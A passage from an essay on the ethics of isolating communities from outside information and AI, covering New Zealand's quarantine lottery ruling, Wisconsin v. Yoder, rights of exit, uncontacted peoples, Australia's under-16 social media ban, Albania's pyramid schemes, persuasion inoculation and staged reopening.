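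In *Grounded Kiwis Group Incorporated v Minister of Health*, the judge, Mallon (2022), accepted most of the government's case. The group didn't dispute the aim of keeping the virus out, and the judge found that 14 days in a facility was a reasonable and proportionate way to achieve it. Officials had considered letting travellers isolate at home. But modelling suggested that this had cut transmission by only 35 per cent when the government tried it early in the pandemic, and she held that ministers were entitled to be cautious.

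She objected to how the government shared out the rooms. A lottery is suitable when nobody has a better claim than anyone else, as with tickets for Wimbledon, but this one gave a disc jockey with a temporary visa for a music festival the same chance as a citizen who had been trying to get home for a year. One woman had been trying since November 2020 and still had no room after six rounds. Another, whose stepfather had advanced cancer, was number 22,081 in the first round.

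Officials had compared six ways of running the bookings, including a waiting list and a weighted ballot. The government couldn't show why it had been unable to prioritize people who had already waited too long. It reserved some rooms for emergencies, but the rules were so narrow that in September officials declined 497 applications and approved 508. The responsible ministry also had no way to find out who was suffering unreasonable delays, although the campaigners had collected such information with a simple survey.

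Mallon concluded that the system unjustifiably limited the right to return to the extent that it didn't let officials consider people's circumstances and give priority where necessary. *New Zealand's pandemic border fortress* (Knight and Norton, 2022) describes her assessment as mixed. The government was already dismantling the system when she ruled in April 2022, so the ruling vindicated people who had waited but probably didn't bring anyone home sooner.

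Her reasoning would apply to most gates, because most have exceptions that someone has to ration. If a country banned a powerful AI model but licensed 500 users, it would need to explain, for example, why it had licensed a games company before a hospital. It would also need to record who was waiting and how the delay affected them.

### Groups that isolate their own members

The treaties bind governments, so they don't directly bind a rabbi who forbids chatbots. They do require governments to protect people from some interference by private parties. But a state that overrules the rabbi may violate his congregation's rights to practise its religion and to associate with whom it chooses.

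The best-known case on this conflict is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and a local court fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for keeping their 14- and 15-year-olds at home after the eighth grade. The US Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It reasoned that high school would expose the children to values hostile to their religion, and that another year or two of classes would do little for people who were going to farm in an Amish settlement. The Court also gave weight to the three centuries in which the Amish had supported themselves, so a new community could not easily make the same claim.

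Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He accepted testimony from Yoder's daughter Frieda that she shared her father's objection to high school, but nobody had asked the other two children. He argued that children have their own constitutionally protected interests, and Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, notes that three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed. Justice Potter Stewart answered that nothing in the record suggested that the children's beliefs differed from their parents', according to Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*. That reply is weak, since the record could hardly show a disagreement that nobody had asked about. Justice Byron White pointed out that many Amish children leave the community as adults and then have to make their way in the larger world.

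Hearing the children would not have solved the problem. A 14-year-old in a courtroom may be afraid to contradict her father, and one who has met only Amish adults can't compare their lives with anything else. A private conversation with someone the family did not choose would be better evidence than testimony in court or no testimony at all.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave even very strict groups alone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he compares a liberal society to a sea of islands, each an association with its own rules. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that for Kukathas, freedom of association matters even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by their conscience. Members who won't keep the rules can leave, or the group can expel them. The society is liberal because people may form islands and move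 between them, even if life on some islands is not free at all.

Kukathas doesn't think a government should decide which islands are good enough. In *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, a review of Kukathas's book, Fagan observes that religious disagreements have often survived centuries of debate. An authority strong enough to settle them could do great damage. For much of the twentieth century, for example, Australia and Canada took Indigenous children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good.

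The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied that many members can't use the freedom to leave on which Kukathas relies. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she argued that girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood to think of themselves as subordinate. A woman who leaves may lose her children and everyone she knows. The people with the best reasons to leave are therefore often the least able to. Okin also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between her rights and her community, when she might want to stay and change it.

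Kukathas holds that people are free to leave a community even if they would lose a great deal by leaving, as long as leaving isn't forbidden. This is tenable for an adult who understands what they would lose, but not for a nine-year-old, who cannot legally leave home, or for someone who doesn't know there is anywhere to go.

A state can do a lot for such people without ruling on anyone's doctrine, by making sure that members can leave and otherwise letting the group run itself. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights supports this much. It holds that governments sometimes have to protect people within their own family or culture, and that those too young to choose for themselves need special protection. One of its examples is a child whose parents refuse vaccination because of false scientific claims.

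### What a real right of exit needs

The right of exit is a member's real ability to leave. It requires at least four things.

- *Schooling.* Leavers have to read and write the language used outside, and most need a qualification that employers recognise. In 2019 a large Satmar boys' school in New York gave state tests in reading and mathematics to more than 1,000 pupils, and The New York Times reported in 2022 that every one of them had failed. Hasidic girls often get more secular teaching than boys, so Okin's description of schooling doesn't hold everywhere.
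- *Money.* In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men whom a Hutterite farming colony had expelled for joining another church asked for a share of its property. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, because members of the colony owned nothing individually. They left with almost nothing after years of work.
- *Contacts.* A leaver needs somewhere to sleep on the first night and somebody to phone. Charities such as Footsteps in New York and Hillel in Israel help people who leave Haredi communities, but only those who dare to get in touch. Malki, the young woman who planned her departure with a chatbot, had been too frightened to do so.
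- *Knowledge that alternatives exist.* Members need to know that people like them have left and built ordinary lives, and what the law lets them refuse, such as a forced marriage.

A member who lacks any one of these may be unable to leave. If 70 per cent of members had each of the four, and having one did not affect the chance of having another, only 24 per cent would have all four. In practice, the same people probably lack several at once. A girl who left school early, for example, is also less likely to have savings or friends outside.

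Restrictions on AI mainly affect members' contacts and knowledge, since a chatbot can tell a teenager privately how others have left. A duty to report other people's AI use, like the one in Satmar, makes it risky even to ask. A community can keep its ban and still meet its obligation by guaranteeing other sources, such as a private meeting with an outside adviser for every 16-year-old and access to helplines on every phone. Leaders who refuse even this can't claim that members stay by choice.

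High retention doesn't prove that members are free to leave. About 85 per cent of Amish young people join the church as adults, which could mean that they are content or that eight years of school left them with few other prospects. Unlike many closed groups, Amish churches baptise people only when they are old enough to decide, and generally shun only those who leave after baptism, so a young person can leave before baptism without losing contact with their family.

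A state that isolates its citizens also owes them a way out. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. North Koreans who were free to leave would still face censorship at home, but if they stayed, we could infer something about what they wanted.

### Isolation that outsiders enforce

Some small indigenous groups in the Amazon, on North Sentinel Island and in a few other places avoid nearly all contact with outsiders. Many descend from people who fled massacres or slavery. Until the 1980s, Brazil's indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, sent expeditions to attract such groups with gifts, and many of the people it contacted died of disease. Brazil changed its policy in 1987 and now tries to protect the land of isolated peoples, contacting them only if they seek contact or are in grave danger.

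The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged this approach in *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in Science. They argued that small isolated populations are unlikely to survive in the long run because loggers, miners and drug traffickers will reach them, and that a government that keeps its doctors away leaves first contact to these outsiders. Walker and Hill wanted governments to initiate carefully planned contact, with translators and medical staff who would stay for more than a year. They also doubted that the groups would choose isolation if they knew that contact no longer had to mean massacre or slavery.

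Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples' rights, called the proposal dangerous and misleading. Its director, Stephen Corry, replied that isolated peoples are perfectly viable as long as others stay off their land. He argued that the editorial would help those who want to open up the Amazon for its resources. He thought the isolated peoples should decide whether to make contact.

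First contact has often been deadly. In another 2015 study, *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Hill and Lisa Sattenspiel collected records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, an average of about 94 per epidemic, in societies that often had only a few hundred members. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the deaths. Death rates were lower in later decades and also fell with time since peaceful contact. These figures cover only recorded epidemics, and the worst may be missing because nobody survived to report them.

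Two later cases show how much medical help can matter. In 1984 loggers in Peru seized four members of the Nahua people and took them to a town. After they returned home, diseases from outside killed roughly half of the Nahua within a few years. In 2014 a few young people from an isolated group walked into a village in the Brazilian state of Acre. They told interpreters that outsiders had attacked their people. They caught influenza in the village, but a medical team treated them, and they recovered and went back to the forest. Neither case tests Walker and Hill's proposal, because no government planned either meeting.

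The disagreement depends on how likely accidental contact is. Suppose, using invented figures, that planned contact would kill 5 per cent of a group and accidental contact 40 per cent. Planned contact then saves lives only if the chance of an accident is above 12.5 per cent. If that chance is 1 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes 12.5 per cent after about 13 years, which favours Walker and Hill. If guards could cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, it would take more than 130 years, which favours Survival. The true risk depends largely on whether governments will keep paying for guards. The comparison also depends on whether they would pay doctors to stay after planned contact, which a government unwilling to fund guards probably wouldn't do.

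Recent events suggest that the guarding is unreliable. In March 2025 an American visitor landed on North Sentinel Island despite India's ban and left a coconut and a can of cola on the beach. The police arrested him afterwards, too late to protect the islanders if he had carried measles. In September 2025 a Peruvian government commission voted against a reserve for isolated peoples that indigenous organisations had sought for about two decades. The following month, Survival International counted 196 isolated groups in ten countries and warned that half could disappear within ten years if governments and companies did nothing. The count is a useful guide, but the ten-year warning is a campaign group's forecast rather than a measured rate.

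A government that waits can still make contact later, but it can't undo contact, which is a good reason to leave the first move to the isolated group unless a disaster is already under way. Governments can prepare without making contact by vaccinating neighbouring villages, training interpreters, keeping a medical team ready and removing loggers. Walker and Hill's warning about accidental contact makes these preparations more urgent, whether or not they are right about planned contact.

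### Consent to not knowing

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants governments to seek free, prior and informed consent before making decisions about science that affect indigenous peoples. Nobody can seek it from the people of North Sentinel Island, because asking would itself be contact. They clearly refuse visitors when they drive boats away, but they do so without knowing that vaccines exist.

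Any community that keeps information out has a version of this problem. To give informed consent, people need to know what they are giving up, but telling them would let in the information they agreed to exclude. Their lack of interest beforehand is also poor evidence of consent. Many of the Beijing students ignored free access to the uncensored internet, yet some of those the researchers encouraged to read foreign news later paid for access. A censor could reply that reading the news had changed the students, and that their earlier preferences should count. No neutral method exists for choosing between a person's views before and after exposure, and a person who regrets learning something can't unlearn it.

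Members can consent to a rule without seeing everything it blocks. An adult can understand and accept "no instructions for making pathogens" without reading any. This works best for data hazards, where people can tell from a description of the category what they will miss, and badly for a category such as "arguments against our faith", because someone who has never heard the arguments can't judge how good they are. Even for a sensible category, consent covers only the adults who gave it, and only while they can withdraw it. A community could make members wait a week before it lifts the restriction for them, which would prevent decisions made in a bad moment without keeping anyone in for good.

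Somebody also has to check that the gatekeeper blocks only what members agreed to. Independent reviewers could read a sample of the blocked material, order the release of anything members didn't agree to block, and publish how much they released. The gatekeeper shouldn't choose the reviewers, and at least one should be a former member, who will recognise what a teenager in trouble might look for. The reviewers should also hear from people whose requests the gatekeeper refused, since New Zealand's officials went wrong partly because they never collected such information.

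A panel that reviews weapon designs could itself leak them, so it should be small and its members should have the same security checks as the people who guard the designs. In a religious community, members who believe that heresy corrupts its readers won't want to review it, and they may not trust an outsider who does. They might accept an outsider who can release only information about health, safety and the law.

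A restriction with an expiry date ends unless someone makes the case for it again. Without one, it can remain in force after its reasons have gone. In *Free to Be Church Trust v Minister for Covid 19 Response* (2024), a case about pandemic rules, the Court of Appeal of New Zealand held that ministers have a duty to keep reviewing measures that limit rights. It also held that such a measure doesn't automatically become unlawful on the day when, with hindsight, its justification ran out. That protects officials who act in good faith, but people under the restriction have to rely on those officials to notice that circumstances have changed.

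Renewing a restriction can become a habit. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until 2000. Renewal votes are even easier to win in an isolated community, because the voters know little about what the restriction keeps out. Before each vote, the community could let some willing adults live without the restriction for a few months and then tell the others what they thought of it, in general terms if the details are dangerous. The interval between votes also affects how long people born inside must wait for a say. If everyone over 18 can vote, they will have one by the age of 23 when the restriction expires every five years, but some will be nearly 48 when it expires every 30.

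## Checking whether isolation works and planning its end

People who vote on whether to renew a restriction need to know whether it has protected anyone. Australia is trying to find out whether its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 has done so. The ban began on 10 December 2025 and covers at least ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Companies must take reasonable steps to keep these children from having accounts, but the children and their parents face no penalty.

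The regulator, eSafety, started collecting evidence before the ban took effect. According to its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each, and will follow the same families for more than two years. Software will record how some of the children use their phones, and researchers will link survey answers to school test results and medical records. eSafety also registered its plans publicly, which makes it harder to report only the most flattering results later. Because eSafety also enforces the ban, it has an interest in the outcome, but a Stanford University laboratory and a group of independent academics reviewed its first findings.

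### Compliance, use and harm

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a clear fall in accounts and a much smaller fall in use. The findings cover 803 children aged 10 to 15, whom the survey team questioned again about three months into the ban.

| Share of children | Before the ban | Three months in |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
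| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Counting accounts alone would overstate the ban's effect, because children can watch many videos without logging in or borrow a brother's account. The number of accounts fell by about a fifth. Roughly 70 per cent of the children who had an account before the ban still had one, and only about 6 per cent had stopped using the restricted platforms altogether.

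We can't tell from this whether children are better off. Most reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65 per cent said the ban had not affected them. eSafety didn't expect wellbeing to improve so soon. The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because a child whose parents think she is offline may find it harder to tell them that someone is bullying her online.

Some of these changes might have happened anyway. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and a new school year had begun. Surveying children in a similar country without a ban would help to separate the ban's effects from those of age and the school year. Churches could arrange a better comparison. If 20 churches want to adopt a filter, they can draw lots so that ten start now and ten a year later. After the first year, any large difference between the two groups would probably be due to the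 filter, though 20 churches are too few to reveal a small one.

Australian children could admit to using TikTok without getting into trouble, but in a congregation where members must report each other's AI use, hardly anyone would answer honestly. A method called randomised response can help. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 62 per cent of people say "yes", about 50 points come from those who tossed heads and 12 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 24 per cent of members use AI. With 400 people, however, this estimate could easily be 10 points too high or too low, compared with about 4 points for an ordinary survey in which everyone told the truth.

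Surveys show how many people get through a barrier, and testing the barrier helps show how. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that independent testers had already found that the age checks let children through. Among the children who kept an account, half told eSafety that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, while only 7 per cent had used a VPN. Blocking VPNs would therefore have done little about the main problem, which was that platforms didn't ask for users' ages.

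Nobody can judge a barrier against rare disasters by counting the harm. If an attack would happen on average once in 50 years without a barrier, the chance of ten years with no attack would be about 82 per cent even if the barrier did nothing. The designers have to rely on tests and near misses, such as a forbidden model found on the island before anyone used it.

### Signs of failure

The spread of bypass tools through a community is a warning sign, but their absence doesn't prove that isolation is working. Few Australian children needed a VPN because the platforms made so little effort to stop them. If the platforms start checking ages properly, more children will probably get VPNs even as total use of the platforms falls, so the government should look at both numbers together. It should also check whether children are moving to platforms the ban doesn't cover. The share using Pinterest,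 one of those platforms, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent, although eSafety can't yet tell whether the ban caused this.

A growing number of exemptions is another sign. If a town that bans AI lets 20 businesses use it in the first year and 400 in the fifth, the ban no longer reflects how people live. If the exempt businesses have not suffered the harm the town feared, the ban may have been unnecessary. But the town may have exempted only the businesses least likely to be harmed, so it should exempt some ordinary applicants too before drawing that conclusion.

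If penalties keep rising while use stays the same, a government is probably punishing people for a policy that doesn't work. Australia plans to double the maximum penalty for companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, defended the ban by pointing out that minimum drinking ages don't achieve full compliance either. A law can be useful even when many people break it, but the government still has to show that this one is. Higher penalties may well help, since many companies had barely begun to check ages. If use doesn't fall after the penalty doubles, another increase will be much harder to justify.

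eSafety argues that nobody can yet judge whether the ban will achieve its aims, because the platforms have not properly carried it out. This is reasonable after three months. But supporters of any failing policy can blame poor enforcement indefinitely, so a government should set a date after which failure to enforce a ban counts as failure of the ban. The best early evidence in the ban's favour is that fewer children now think everyone their age uses social media, and fewer parents feel pressure to allow what other parents allow. If those changes matter, use should fall in the later surveys.

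### Albania's pyramid schemes

Even a barrier that works can leave people badly prepared for its removal. Isolated peoples often have no immunity to common diseases, and Japan had outdated weapons when American warships forced it to open. Albanians lacked experience with money.

From 1945 to 1985, under the dictator Enver Hoxha, Albania was almost completely cut off from outside influences and information. Hoxha abolished nearly all private property, broke with the Soviet Union and then with China because he considered them too moderate, and built about half a million bunkers, one for every six Albanians. When Albania began to move to a market economy in 1991, it was the poorest and most isolated country in Europe, and most people had never dealt with a market institution (Christopher Jarvis, *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania*, International Monetary Fund, 2000).

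The economy soon grew by nearly 10 per cent a year, but three state banks held more than 90 per cent of deposits, and a payment from one to another could take over 15 days. People kept much of their money in cash and looked for somewhere better to put it. Companies offered them 4 to 5 per cent interest a month. Some of these companies owned real businesses, such as supermarkets, and many Albanians believed they also made money by smuggling goods into Yugoslavia, which was under United Nations sanctions.

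The companies either were pyramid schemes from the start or became pyramid schemes during 1996. A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones, so it looks sound only while enough new money comes in. The sanctions ended in December 1995, and the companies raised their rates soon afterwards. New schemes with no real investments then offered even higher rates. By November 1996, one called Xhafferi was promising to triple people's money in three months. At that rate, a debt of $10 million grows to $810 million in a year, about 30 per cent of Albania's national income at the time.

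People sold their houses to invest, and farmers sold their livestock. One resident said that Tirana, the capital, smelled and sounded like a slaughterhouse that autumn. Jarvis puts depositors at 51 per cent of the population in his study, but at about two thirds in his shorter article, *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (2000). The lower figure is the sum of each company's creditors, so it includes some people twice, but it also leaves out two companies. His figures for what the schemes owed range from almost half of national income to 64 per cent.

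The governor of the central bank had warned the government every month since the start of the year. The finance minister did not warn the public until October, and in response many people accused the IMF of trying to close Albania's most successful firms. On 19 November a scheme called Sude failed to pay its investors, and confidence in the others collapsed. Riots began in January 1997. By March the government had resigned and lost control of the south, soldiers and police had deserted, and crowds were looting the armouries. About 2,000 people died in the violence.

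Jarvis found that the direct economic damage was surprisingly limited. Output fell by 7 per cent in 1997, mostly because of the disorder, and grew by 8 per cent the next year. The government refused to use taxes to compensate investors, which he considers one of its best decisions. It had also frozen the bank accounts of two schemes, whose depositors got back about half of their money. He expected the other schemes to have far less to return.

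### How much the isolation explains

Jarvis rejects the idea that isolation made Albanians uniquely gullible. Russia and Romania also had large pyramid schemes in the 1990s, and smaller ones appeared in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. In 1720 Isaac Newton, then in charge of Britain's mint, lost money in the South Sea Bubble, a fraud that also deceived much of the British aristocracy. Jarvis puts more blame on Albania's weak banks, unclear laws and corrupt politicians. Several schemes gave money to the ruling party's election campaign. When the central bank concluded that the companies were breaking a new banking law, the chief prosecutor said the law didn't apply to them.

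But his own evidence allows for isolation as a cause. His shorter article lists people's unfamiliarity with financial markets among the reasons the schemes grew, and he notes that richer countries have more people who can tell a believable rate of return from an impossible one. Russians and Romanians had also lived for decades with little private finance, so the schemes in their countries don't rule out inexperience as a cause. They show only that such schemes could grow in countries less closed than Albania. Closure probably also contributed to the weak institutions, since a country without private banks has no reason to train people to supervise them.

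One country's history is not enough to separate these causes, but the precautions for ending isolation are much the same under either explanation. Albanians would have been safer if they had learned how such frauds work and the government had set up a competent regulator before the companies began taking deposits.

### Practice before exposure

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people can build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. In his experiments, people easily gave up beliefs they had never heard anyone challenge, such as the belief that brushing your teeth is good for you. They held on to these beliefs better if they had first read weak arguments against them, along with rebuttals. This suggests that a community that protects its beliefs from all criticism may make them easier to overturn.

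In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea that teaches people to recognise methods of manipulation. They made five short videos, each about one method, such as blaming a scapegoat, attacking a person instead of their argument, or pretending that there are only two choices. In six experiments, they randomly assigned 6,464 people to watch one of these videos or an unrelated one, then showed them social media posts. Those who had seen the relevant video were better at spotting manipulation and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

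They also ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where 22,632 people took part in the test. Viewers answered one question within about a day, and the videos improved recognition by about 5 per cent on average. The effect is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. Such a quick test cannot show whether the skill lasts for months, and recognising a trick in a quiz is easier than resisting it when you are lonely or short of money. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* describes a British experiment with 2,430 people that came closer to real behaviour. Participants saw real misinformation on a simulated social media site, and those who had received this kind of training engaged with less of it.

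People may need different training to resist persuasion by AI, because AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. A person could learn to spot scapegoating and still be misled by a stream of calm, relevant statements, some of them false. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI failures themselves, not just hear about them, but it doesn't test this theory.

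*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short form of practice in which participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model during its training. Afterwards, AI was less able to persuade them in several realistic scenarios. The training also improved their knowledge of AI, but neither how much they thought they knew nor how much they trusted AI explained the effect. Nobody yet knows why the training worked, and the result does not show that it would protect someone who talks to a persuasive AI every day.

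A community can still use the general method of letting people practise while mistakes do little harm. A school in a country like Albania could run a pyramid scheme with tokens, pay the first pupils generously, and let it collapse in the third week. Before a community allows outside chatbots, volunteers could talk to one instructed to mislead them and then see which of its claims were false. Leaders could abuse this method by teaching members weak versions of good arguments, so that members dismiss the real ones when they hear them. People from outside the community should therefore help write the exercises.

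### Reopening in stages

An island that has banned foreign AI for ten years could open in stages, starting with what it can most easily correct or switch off.

| Stage | What the island allows | Why at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign medical, weather and price data | Islanders can compare it with other sources |
| 2 | Foreign books and news in the library | Everyone reads the same text and can discuss it |
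| 3 | A foreign chatbot in the library, for two hours a week | Staff can help, and can switch it off |
| 4 | Foreign chatbots at home | Problems are harder to notice, but the island can still block the service |
| 5 | Downloaded models and agents that act for people | Nobody can recall every copy or undo everything an agent has done |

Before stage 1 begins, the island should write down what would justify moving to each later stage. For example, it might open stage 4 if volunteers who use the library chatbot for a year lose no more money to fraud than other islanders do. Leaders who never want to open could set a condition that no one can meet, such as proof that foreign AI is harmless. To prevent this, each condition should include a number and a date, and someone independent of the leaders should decide whether the island has met it. Leaders could also stop forever at stage 1 and call the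 island open, so the plan should require them to publish their reasons whenever they miss a date.

The hardest thing to agree on will be what counts as harm. If the island counts every member who changes their beliefs or moves away as harmed, even a successful opening will look like a failure. A censor would count the Beijing students' new plans to study abroad as harm, though the students might see them as an opportunity. The island should mainly measure harms that people would regret whatever they believe, such as losing their savings or being threatened, and ask members privately whether they are glad of the change.

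The island also needs the power to pause the opening, with a threshold high enough that bad luck alone rarely triggers it. Suppose 200 households join stage 4, and about four of them would normally lose money to fraud in a year. If the island pauses when nine or more do, it will pause by chance in about 2 per cent of years. If the opening triples the rate of fraud, it will pause in about 84 per cent of years. A pause can easily become permanent, especially if the people who ordered it also decide when to lift it. It should end automatically after, say, three months unless independent reviewers publish evidence for extending it.

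Finally, each remaining restriction should expire unless the islanders renew it. Australia's social media law has a weaker safeguard. It requires a review within two years of the ban's start, but the ban continues if the review is inconclusive. The reviewers may also have to begin before they see the final evaluation report, which eSafety expects to publish in early 2028.

When the consequences of letting a restriction expire would be irreversible, it should continue until a vote ends it, and outsiders should regularly review whether it is too broad. For example, if a deadlocked parliament let controls on pathogen designs lapse for a week, the designs could spread permanently.

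Even where expiry is appropriate, it may change little. If voters renew a five-year restriction nine times out of ten, it will last 50 years on average. Requiring fresh evidence each time might lower the renewal rate to seven in ten and the average to about 17 years. But an enclave that has used AI to shape its members' beliefs from birth might renew every restriction unanimously. So while the island is still open enough for members to object, it should forbid irrevocable instructions to its AI gatekeeper, the sort of commitment Christiano leaned towards restricting. It should also make sure its voters always include some people who have lived elsewhere.
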